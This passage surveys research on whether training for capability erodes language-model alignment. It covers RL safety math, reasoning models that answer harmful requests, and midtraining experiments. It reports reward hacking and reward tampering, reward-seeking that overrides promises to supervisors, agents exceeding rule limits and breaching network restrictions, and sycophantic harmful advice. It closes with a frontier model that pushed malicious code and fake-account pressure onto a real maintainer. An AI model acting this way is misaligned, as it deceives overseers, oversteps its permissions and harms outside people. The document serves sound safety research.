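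A few of the fine-tuned models improved a lot at one task, but the size of the gain poorly predicted how much safety they lost. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, Gemma's accuracy on mathematical word problems rose from 28.5% to 63.3%, while its rate of harmful answers rose only from 1.8% to 2.9%. Llama-2 lost far more safety when fine-tuned to summarize dialogues. But these are narrow skills, and part of the improvement may come from learning the expected format.

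The Qwen3-32B experiment looks most like a sharp left turn, because the model's score on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, rose while its alignment fell. However, the model was recovering an ability it already had. Alignment training on another model's answers had cut its score from about 70% to 46%, and harmless training on its own answers then restored it. When de la Fuente and Conmy instead mixed the model's own answers into the alignment training from the start, the model scored 69% on GPQA and misbehaved in only 4% of the scenarios. The model could be both capable and aligned, so the order of training explains the loss of alignment better than the recovered ability does.

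Anyone who produces a capability jump through training will face the same ambiguity. If 100 harmless examples can weaken refusals, a fall in alignment after a jump could come from changing the weights rather than from the new capability. The comparison copy would therefore need a similar amount of training that adds no capability. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code is a more direct test, because it can add much more capability than any of the training described here.

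## Whether alignment survives capability-focused reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code rewards only correct answers, so any effect on a model's alignment is a side effect. Studies disagree sharply about this effect. In one, models were about as safe after reinforcement learning as before. In another, models that had refused nearly all harmful requests answered most of them after being trained in reasoning.

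### How the training works

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several solutions to each problem, often eight. A program checks each solution by comparing its final answer with the known one or by running its code against tests, and gives it a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Training then adjusts the weights to make solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a common version of this procedure.

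Developers often add a penalty for departing from the starting model. Training then tries to maximize

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the model in training and π₀ is the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as π comes to favour answers that π₀ would rarely have given. The number β sets the price of departing. Some developers leave the penalty out, and the training recipe in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) sets it to zero.

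### The link between success and safety

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, worked out how this objective affects safety. They treat a model as choosing one of a finite number of reasoning paths and then writing an answer. The starting model takes path r with probability p(r). An answer along that path is correct with probability g(r) and safe with probability s(r).

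Suppose training changes the path probabilities from p to q. The objective is then

Σ q(r) g(r) − β Σ q(r) log[q(r) / p(r)],

which one can rearrange as β log Z − β KL(q ‖ p*), where

p*(r) = p(r) w(r) / Z, with w(r) = e^(g(r)/β) and Z = Σ p(r) w(r).

A KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when q = p*. Training therefore multiplies each path's probability by a weight that grows exponentially with the path's success, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

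Average safety after training is E[s w] / E[w], where both averages use the starting model's probabilities. Subtracting the original average E[s] gives

change in safety = Cov(s, w) / E[w].

The covariance is positive if more successful paths tend to be safer and negative if they tend to be less safe. If safety and success are independent, the covariance is zero and safety does not change. Cho and colleagues present the formula as an upper limit on the size of the change, but their proof shows that it gives the exact change.

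For example, suppose a model has two equally likely paths. One always succeeds and is safe 60% of the time, while the other never succeeds and is always safe. Average safety starts at 0.80. With β = 1, the covariance is −0.172 and the mean weight is 1.859, so average safety falls by about 0.09.

| β | Weight of the successful path | How often the model takes it | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|
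| Before training | – | 50% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 88% | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | Over 99.99% | 0.60 |

Neither path has become less safe. The model just takes the less safe one more often.

Biologists call this relationship the Price equation and use it to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to GRPO. In a simulation with a small table of possible actions, a trait that the reward function ignored became more common when it was correlated with reward and less common when the correlation was negative. If no action showed the trait, its frequency could not change. Similarly, models presumably almost never refuse to solve an equation, so training on equations gives reinforcement learning few refusals to select against.

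### What the theorem assumes

The result depends on strong assumptions. Each path must keep the same success rate and safety throughout training, and training must reach the best possible value of the objective. The reassuring case also requires safety and success to be independent. Cho and colleagues expect this independence when the reward is well designed, for example when it is zero outside the target task.

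The proof also solves the problem separately for each prompt, as if a model could change how it answers algebra questions without affecting how it answers requests for poison. A real network uses the same weights for both, so training on one can change the other. The theorem leaves out this spillover, which the earlier results on fine-tuning with harmless data suggest can do a lot of damage.

The penalty also offers little protection at the researchers' settings of β = 0.0001 for the smaller models and 0.001 for the larger one. At 0.001, a path that succeeds one percentage point more often than another gets about 22,000 times the other path's weight. Cho and colleagues derive a worst-case limit on the change in safety when independence fails, but it is loose. In the two-path example with β = 1, the limit is 0.46 and the true change is 0.09. As β approaches zero, the limit approaches 1. Safety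 only ranges from 0 to 1, so a limit of 1 rules out nothing.

The theorem's most serious restriction for the sharp left turn is that it assumes a fixed set of paths. The formula multiplies probabilities that the starting model already had, so a path with probability zero stays at zero. Soares is worried about a system that finds approaches it never had before, and the theorem can't be used to judge how safe those would be.

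### Experiments on Qwen2.5

Cho and colleagues compared models before and after training, using Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights. They trained some themselves and took others from public projects. Five datasets of unsafe prompts covered hate speech, controversial topics, physical danger, harmful questions and a broad mixture called BeaverTails. One grading model scored each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 4, and another classified it as harmful or harmless.

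On average, reinforcement learning changed the harmfulness score by −0.019, indistinguishable from zero, and slightly reduced the share of harmful answers. By contrast, two public models that had learned to reason by supervised fine-tuning scored 0.828 higher on harmfulness than the model they started from, and their share of harmful answers was about 25 percentage points higher. The reinforcement learning algorithm, the size of the model and the choice between mathematics and code made little difference.

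These averages are less reassuring next to the gains in capability. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and the share of harmful answers on BeaverTails, the largest of the five safety datasets. "Instruct" marks models that had already received instruction training.

| Starting model | Training | MATH500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 64.6% → 78.2% | 26.1% → 28.2% |
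| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.6% → 80.2% | 62.6% → 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning | 77.2% → 76.2% | 14.3% → 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning | 81.6% → 82.2% | 9.9% → 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 81.6% → 93.2% | 9.9% → 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 81.6% → 91.6% | 9.9% → 50.3% |

None of the reinforcement learning runs in the table combines a fairly safe starting model with a large gain in mathematics. The two models that gained a lot were already relatively unsafe, and one of them gave harmful answers to most of the prompts before training. The two instruct models were safer but hardly improved at mathematics. On AIME 2024, a harder competition, reinforcement learning raised the 32-billion-weight model from 13.3% to 16.7%, or one more correct answer out of 30, while the supervised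 models reached 60% and 53.3%.

The larger instruct model also became somewhat less safe on BeaverTails, despite gaining so little capability. The supervised fine-tuned models lost more safety than the models trained with reinforcement learning, which suggests that the training method matters. But they also gained far more capability, which may explain part of the difference. Capability gain doesn't fully explain the safety loss, since OpenThinker gained slightly more capability than s1.1 and lost much less safety.

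### Safety failures in reasoning models

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) found large losses of safety after reasoning training. They tested open reasoning models from several families on 313 clearly harmful requests. The original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, while the reasoning models built from them did so 60–95% of the time. The reasoning training covered subjects such as mathematics and code and was not meant to affect safety. Some of the models had learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, so avoiding supervised fine-tuning does not guarantee safety.

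The models could still identify harmful requests, answering correctly at least 95% of the time when Yong and Bach asked them directly whether the same requests were safe. In their written reasoning, the models often described a request as harmful and then assumed an innocent purpose that the user had never mentioned. The researchers did not find the common phrases for such assumptions in s1.1's training data, so that model probably did not copy this pattern from its examples.

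*Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap inside the network. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would refuse. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply just before the answer. Better-aligned ones, including a version of Qwen3, showed little or no drop. Reasoning training apparently does not have to cause this failure, although the developers of the safer models may have prevented it with safety training.

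These models retained their knowledge of what to refuse better than their tendency to refuse, which is a mild version of what Soares predicts for capable systems. But the failure was easy to repair. Yong and Bach restored refusals in one model to over 95% by including just 50 safety examples in its training, with little effect on its reasoning. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) made reasoning models safer by training them on refusals the models themselves had written when told that a request was harmful. Nothing suggests that these models resisted correction the way OpenMind's system would.

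### OpenAI's test of alignment midtraining

Alignment might survive reinforcement learning better if a model learned it before that training began. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested this on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. The paper used fictional documents from an earlier study by Tice and colleagues, which had found that models trained on text about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs came to behave the same way.

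The experiment compared three versions of one pretrained model. The first was trained on 230,000 documents, or about 340 million tokens, in which AIs choose the aligned action. The second was trained on the same amount of text about AIs that choose the misaligned action. The third skipped this stage. The documents took forms such as news articles, textbook chapters and film plots, and explained why the AI had avoided the alternative. In one story, an AI that checks another AI's code stays honest with its overseers. In the misaligned counterpart, the AI notices a security flaw and keeps quiet.

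All three versions then received the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning problems, with no safety training. They scored about equally on tests of science and programming, so differences in ability cannot explain differences in alignment. OpenAI measured alignment in three settings, each less similar to the documents than the one before.

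The closest test consisted of multiple-choice questions about fictional AIs that had a chance to misbehave. The effect of the documents survived, with the version trained on documents about aligned AIs scoring highest and the version trained on documents about misaligned AIs scoring lowest. The gaps were smaller than in the earlier study, and they were smaller on questions drawn from a textbook than on questions drawn from the material behind the stories.

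In conversation, the effect mostly disappeared. OpenAI used seven evaluations, including tests of deception, blackmail and willingness to remove safety checks. The two midtrained versions scored about the same on five. The version trained on aligned stories did better on blackmail, but the one trained on misaligned stories did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the version with no stories. This may be because training on stories about alignment makes the subject more prominent to a model, however the stories end. The stories could also make the model better at detecting when it is being tested, which the experiment did not control for.

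In the last setting, the models had to carry out tasks, including some where they could secretly break rules and programming problems that they could pass only by cheating. No version was consistently better, and their average scores did not differ significantly.

These results are better evidence that alignment failed to generalize than that reinforcement learning destroyed it. The stories may never have affected behaviour in agent tasks, in which case later training had no effect to remove. The researchers also caution that 340 million tokens may be too few and that other kinds of document might work better.

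Reinforcement learning did not make the models generally less aligned. In a model with no safety training, alignment scores rose during reinforcement learning on every conversational evaluation except blackmail. This counts against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which any increase in capability erodes alignment. However, some of the improvement may come from greater capability rather than better alignment, since a model that reasons better will misunderstand fewer rules. The multiple-choice scores of the version with aligned stories stayed level or fell slightly over the same period.

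### Midtraining on reasoning about harm

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, got more durable results with a different kind of document. They started with about 185,000 prompts, 23% of them unsafe. For each prompt, the model itself wrote a short document setting out the task, the relevant facts, the possible consequences and the best way to respond, followed by a chain of reasoning and an answer. Another model filtered the results. Harmless and harmful prompts had the same format, so the document for a mathematics problem described how to solve it, while the document for a request for help stealing login details described the harm to the victim and suggested legitimate account recovery instead.

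Training on about 200 million tokens of this material reduced Qwen3-4B's rate of answering harmful requests from 34.1% to 6.6%, and its average score on general tasks rose from 47.6% to 73.1%. Zhao and colleagues then applied GRPO to the original and midtrained versions, using either a mix of safety and general prompts or general prompts alone.

When trained without safety prompts, the original version finished 13.2 points less safe than when trained with them. For the midtrained version, the gap was only 1.4 points. These gaps compare the endpoints of separate training runs, so they do not show that either model became less safe during training. The original version was a base model with little safety to lose, and much of its 13.2-point gap may be safety it never gained. The midtrained version's gap was presumably smaller because it had already learned most of what the safety prompts taught.

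The experiment is also a weaker test of capability-focused training than it appears. Another language model set the reward by grading answers on a five-point scale, so the reward was not strictly verifiable. The model trained on only 5,000 prompts, once each. A longer run on harder problems might have eroded its alignment more.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the aligned stories from Tice and colleagues, using about 1.3 billion tokens. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered after supervised fine-tuning on general tasks with no safety examples.

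| Midtraining | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 13.6% | 11.6% |
| Stories about aligned AIs | 28.0% | 14.5% | 18.0% |
| Reasoning about harm and general tasks | 11.2% | 7.6% | 5.1% |

The stories gave no lasting protection at any size, which agrees with OpenAI's result. The comparison is slightly uneven because the fine-tuning examples came from a different model in each row, but it suggests that the weakness lay at least partly in the stories and not only in OpenAI's reinforcement learning.

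### What would reconcile the results

Much of the difference between the two midtraining experiments' results comes from how far the tests were from the training material. Zhao and colleagues trained models to reason about harmful requests and then tested them on harmful requests. OpenAI found that its stories also still had an effect on questions close to their subject. Neither experiment shows that midtraining produces a tendency that lasts in unfamiliar agent tasks. Someone would have to run OpenAI's agent tests on the models from *Safety Mid-Training* to find out whether the better documents would produce one.

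How a model behaves just before reinforcement learning may also matter. Suppose an honest approach and a dishonest one solve equally many problems, and the model starts out using the honest one 60% of the time. Under Cho and colleagues' formula, the ratio stays at 60 to 40. But in actual training, the more common approach appears in more of the sampled solutions, so it is reinforced more often and its lead can grow. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this a "rich-get-richer" dynamic. Alignment training would then last best if it changed how a model usually solves problems. Training on stories about AIs could easily leave that unchanged, while training on documents that use one format for both safety and mathematics might change it.

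The disagreement between Cho and colleagues and Yong and Bach is harder to resolve. They tested different models, and Yong and Bach set a low threshold for harm, 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. The amount of capability gained could also explain the disagreement, since the safer models in Cho and colleagues' study barely improved. Spillover between prompts could explain it too, because it would grow with the length of training whether or not the model learned anything.

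Comparing the trained model with a copy that gains no capability would help separate these explanations. Researchers would start with two copies of a well-aligned model and train one with verifiable rewards until it became much better at mathematics. The other would receive the same number of updates, of similar size, but with rewards assigned at random. If only the copy that learned mathematics became less safe, either the new ability or the habits that earned the reward could be responsible. Measuring how strongly those habits correlated with reward during training would help determine which.

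The correlation can also come from the reward itself. In all of these experiments, the reward was meant to be neutral about alignment. But if a model can pass a programming test by cheating, the reward directly reinforces cheating, and the covariance between safety and success is negative from the start.

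## When reinforcement learning teaches a competing aim

Training that rewards cheating can give a model a different aim as well as weaken its earlier alignment. Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means scoring well without doing the task the developers intended. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an early case in 2016, in which an agent in a boat-racing game circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. That behavior was confined to the game, but learning to cheat on one task could affect a language model's behavior on others.

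### What else a model learns when it learns to hack

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic looked for this effect in coding environments from the company's production training. Golechha, Black and Bloom write in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that models that discovered reward hacks during reinforcement learning on these tasks later misbehaved in unrelated tests. This resembles the emergent misalignment that follows fine-tuning on insecure code, except that here the models produced the bad examples themselves.

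According to the summary in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), the misbehaviour appeared in realistic agent tasks as well as in standard safety evaluations. More varied safety training reduced it, and so did inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions present the exploit as acceptable, so that a model that uses it is not disobeying. Training on insecure code was harmless when the prompts described the code as educational, possibly for the same reason. Ordinary safety training is less reliable. In a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues, which Eshuijs and colleagues also describe, it did not stop models trained on easy hacks from moving on to more serious ones, such as tampering with their own reward.

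Other experiments have found milder effects. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute report only "some" emergent misalignment outside production training. In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a large set of hackable coding tasks, including some designed to bring out as many kinds of hack as possible. The models learned a wide range of hacks and a weak drive to use them instead of attempting the tasks honestly. Learning to hack therefore doesn't always make a model broadly misaligned, and it is unclear which differences between the training setups explain the results.

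### Breaking rules to get more done

In these cases the reward was faulty, because it paid for work that the model had not done. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, shows that a reward can teach rule-breaking even when it measures useful work accurately. Shen built tasks that an agent can complete within the rules, but where

best reward within the rules < best reward outside the rules.

In one of them, the agent completes jobs using its own computing capacity and a limited allowance of requests to an outside service. The instructions state the limit, but nothing stops the agent from exceeding it, and the extra requests produce real output. Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B with a reward for output alone. The model got more work done, but it also broke the limit much more often when the allowance was tight. When only a quarter of the training tasks contained such a conflict between the rules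 and the reward, the model still broke the rules for profit in 97.9% of attempts on the task after 128 updates.

In a software-repair task, the reward depended on reports rather than on the software. The score rose almost to its maximum while the actual repairs got worse. An experimenter who looked only at reward would have seen the same improvement in both tasks.

Some violations appeared on tasks where the original model had committed none. Reinforcement learning may have created this behaviour, or it may have amplified something too rare to notice before. One of these comparisons used 36 attempts, and a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time has about a 70% chance of not appearing in that many.

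Shen also tried subtracting a fixed penalty λ whenever the agent broke a rule. In theory, obeying becomes the best strategy once λ exceeds the difference between the two rewards above. The penalty partly reversed violations that the model had already learned, and its effect carried over to 32 new tasks whose requirements changed during the task. Models trained with the penalty completed 89.1% of these tasks without a violation, compared with 53.1% for models trained on output alone, and both groups did all of the real work. The method relies on a program that catches every violation, which is easy to provide in a simulated workflow and much harder elsewhere.

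### From hacking the reward to seeking it

All of this can happen even if the model has no idea what a reward is. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would score well and acts on its conclusion. The boat hacked its reward without seeking it. A model could also seek reward without hacking it. For example, it might notice that it could pass a test by hard-coding the answers, conclude that the grader would probably catch this, and solve the problem properly. It would behave exactly as the developers wanted until it encountered a grader it expected to fool.

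To detect this, researchers have to separate what the grader wants from what everyone else wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did so by changing a model's beliefs. The work was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. It had three steps:

1. The researchers generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, about a world in which OpenAI's grader prefers one coding habit and users prefer the opposite. The habits were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks.
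2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used the habit.

If R₁ is the rate of the habit when the grader prefers it and R₂ is the rate when the grader prefers the opposite, the result is

gap = ln[R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂ / (1 − R₂)].

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the model cannot simply be imitating such a description. The test had to set two parties against each other. In an earlier version with only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain habit, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the habit. The two-party version correctly identified whom each of three specially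 trained models was trying to please, at least on short Python tasks.

Højmark and colleagues then applied the test to checkpoints from a single o3 training run at OpenAI that rewarded capability and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, the gap changed comparatively little.

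Another test involved honesty. The model had promised something to a supervisor and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who prefer honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
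| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one when the grader rewarded honesty. Someone using an ordinary honesty test might therefore have concluded that training had improved the model, when its honesty had come to depend more on what it predicted would be rewarded.

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it read any documents, so the 87% doesn't show that the documents caused it to break its promise. It stopped doing so when documents led it to believe that the grader favored honesty. The upward trend was also stronger in some evaluations than in others. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a researcher who posts as vigji repeated the test on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. The amount or variety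 of that training may explain the difference, but nobody has shown this.

Reward hacking and reward-seeking seem to be connected. When Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to hack in other training, its average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. They also report a finding that unspoken reasoning about graders increased over the training of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Suppressing that model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward, so the representation was apparently helping it earn reward.

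### Why the aim might spread along with capability

Cho and colleagues' formula for safety after reinforcement learning compares the start of training with its end. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* gives the equation for a single update:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

T is the average level of a trait, s is how strongly an answer shows it, and ω is the answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The first term is the selection effect in Cho and colleagues' formula. The second term covers changes in the trait score of a given answer. It is zero for any trait that can be judged from the text, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever checkpoint produced it. It can be nonzero for traits measured inside the network, because the direction that represents a concept can change.

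The researchers tested this with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a user's suggested answer, which was right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The sum of the first term over 100 updates closely matched the measured change in how much wrong suggestions swayed the model. However, this sum describes the change after the fact more than it predicts it, because calculating ω requires the model produced by each update.

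A forecast needs some account of why one strategy earns more than another. *Physics of RL* offers a toy model for reward-seeking. At its core is something close to the replicator equation from evolutionary biology,

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂),

where p is the share of answers that reason about reward, r₁ is their average reward and r₂ is the average reward of the rest. If the difference stays constant, the odds p/(1 − p) grow exponentially. Suppose 1% of answers start out reward-seeking and each update multiplies the odds by 1.1. The share is still only about 10% after 25 updates, but reaches 93% after 75. A steady pressure can therefore produce what looks like a sudden change of aim, with no sudden change in what the model can do.

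In the toy model, both strategies also improve with use, and improvement in one environment partly transfers to others. In a single environment, a local rule of thumb may improve quickly enough to beat reward-seeking. But a trick for sorting lists doesn't help with a chemistry question, while working out what the grader will check helps with both. If reward-seeking transfers at least as well as local rules and gives the model some advantage on average, adding environments favours it. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to take over, and this relationship is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

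The post itself calls several of these assumptions unrealistic. One is that a model that gets better at a task without thinking about reward gets no better at it when it does think about reward. One commenter pointed out that context-specific drives might make the best strategies easier to find, which would favour the local rules.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. These measurements could help test the toy model's prediction that more varied training favours reward-seeking.

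That prediction would fill a gap in Soares's argument, in which an attractor well draws systems towards general capability but does not determine their goals. If the prediction is right, varied reinforcement learning creates a well for one particular goal that developers do not want. Developers vary the training tasks to make a model more generally capable, and the same variety would spread the competing aim to every situation where the ability spreads. Erosion is not tied to capability in this way, because a model can lose its refusals without learning anything useful.

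The aim also depends on situational awareness, because a model can't reason about its grader until it understands that it has one. Højmark and colleagues expect more situationally aware models to discover reward-seeking more easily, even without more reinforcement learning. Situational awareness could therefore be the missing skill in a capability overhang.

### Larger models, and more or less harm

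Greater capability does not have a consistent effect, though. Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, to satisfy simulated users. Half the users were susceptible, meaning they rated harmful advice highly if it was what they wanted to hear. One was someone hoping for a modeling career who wanted to take up smoking to stay thin. After training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct told this user, "Go for it!" When a cautious new parent asked about smoking, it suggested ways to manage stress.

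The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated susceptible users than other users. They then correlated each model's largest gap during training with model size.

| Environment | Model's role | Sign that a user is susceptible | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy Talk | Life coach | Character traits stated in the prompt | −0.84 |
| Action Advice | General chatbot | Style of the user's message | +0.81 |
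| Political questions | General chatbot | Style of the user's message | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer as life coaches in Therapy Talk and more harmful in the other two environments. Further experiments traced this difference to features such as the model's role and whether it had to infer who was susceptible. Weak models plausibly could not target their bad advice, because inferring susceptibility from a person's writing takes some ability. In Therapy Talk, the prompt revealed who was susceptible, and larger models could use their ability to earn high ratings with safe answers.

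Despite the paper's title, the main comparison was between models of different sizes, not between models with and without safety training. The evidence on safety training is more indirect. The models learned only from their own answers, so training had little harmful advice to reinforce in a model that rarely gave any at the start. Eshuijs and colleagues found that training on answers the model had not produced itself bypassed this protection. Most existing safety benchmarks did not predict which models would become harmful. A sycophancy benchmark did predict this in Action Advice, where the exploit depended on guessing what the user wanted to hear.

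One model, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5, came close to showing an abrupt turn. In Therapy Talk, it treated the two kinds of user alike for the first half of training. Then its harmful behaviour rose sharply and ended up worse than that of the two smaller models. The researchers suggest that safety training restrained the model at first, and that once this failed, its greater ability made it better at exploiting users.

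### Whether the aim needs a jump, and whether it outlasts the reward

None of these experiments depends on a capability jump. Hacking requires a loophole and enough ability to find it, and even models with half a billion weights learned to exploit susceptible users. The late o3 checkpoint had more training in solving problems than the early one, but it also had more practice at being graded, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. That run also included no safety training, so there was no trained honesty for the new aim to displace. Shen's agents became more capable and less compliant, but their training directly rewarded the violations. A jump could still matter if it let a model find a loophole that ordinary reinforcement would then teach it to exploit.

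The aim can outlast the reward in one sense, since o3 still acted on its beliefs about the grader during the tests, when nobody was rewarding its choices. It is much less certain what the model would do if it believed that no grader existed. It might behave well by doing what a good grader would have wanted. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers a worse outcome, in which seeking reward stops making sense once the system is in use and a more ambitious goal takes its place. Such a goal might need to arise in only one copy, which could pass it to others through shared memory.

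Some evidence already suggests that the aim can lead to actions that training never rewarded. Shen describes an incident in which OpenAI agents looking for solutions to their tasks got around network restrictions and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Meinke attributes this to reward-seeking, since training had surely never rewarded the act of breaking into Hugging Face.

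Unlike OpenMind's system after its turn, a reward-seeker would accept shutdown if it thought the grader favoured that, so developers who control the grader, or the model's beliefs about it, keep some control over the model. But following the grader also makes the aim hard to remove, because a reward-seeker that predicts its grader correctly earns the same reward as an aligned model, which leaves training nothing to correct. Højmark and colleagues warn that if developers penalize a particular bad action, the model may learn only that this action goes unrewarded in that setting.

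## What successive frontier models show

Laboratory experiments rarely measure alignment before and after a large gain in general ability. Successive releases of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, come closer to doing this. During 2026, AI companies released much stronger models every few months and tested the alignment of each one. These releases are a kind of uncontrolled experiment, because the companies changed many things besides capability.

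### The size of the gains

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in interactive environments whose rules a system has to work out for itself. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The model scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so the measured ability still depends a good deal on the setup.

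Pretraining loss also improved quickly. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for models going back to GPT-3.5. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, analysed the trend in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), using 13 models' loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code held out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and has risen by about 17% a year since.

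This break may have an ordinary cause. In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described the model that arrived around March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. If so, the jump reflects a backlog of human work rather than a new kind of system. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small.

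Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. The opposite has now happened too, with a break in the trend for loss but none in two capability indices, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output. The gains of 2026 were therefore large, but whether they were sudden depends on the measure, as it does for smaller models.

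The gains were also broad. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, designed three working electronic devices and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. (Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has more safeguards and is open to everyone.) This breadth fits the first claim of the hypothesis only loosely, because companies train their models on a very wide range of tasks and the claim concerns domains for which nobody optimized the system.

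### Alignment over the same period

Anthropic's assessments mostly don't show each new model behaving worse than the last, as would be expected if capability gains of this size tended to break alignment. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview made "a striking leap" on many benchmarks over its predecessor, Opus 4.6. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the company's assessment, Anthropic considered it the best-aligned model it had released but also the one likely to pose the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

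In June, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview, about as aligned as Opus 4.8, and more aligned than all its other earlier models. The same month, it reported that Sonnet 5, a smaller model, was more aligned than the previous Sonnet but less aligned than the more capable Opus and Mythos models.

These results did not prepare anyone for an incident in July, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well Mythos 5 could attack a simulated computer network, with internet access switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project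 and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Mythos 5 was trying to complete its assigned task, so this looks more like disregard for limits than like a new goal. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, referring to the company's August risk report, attributes the change to increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

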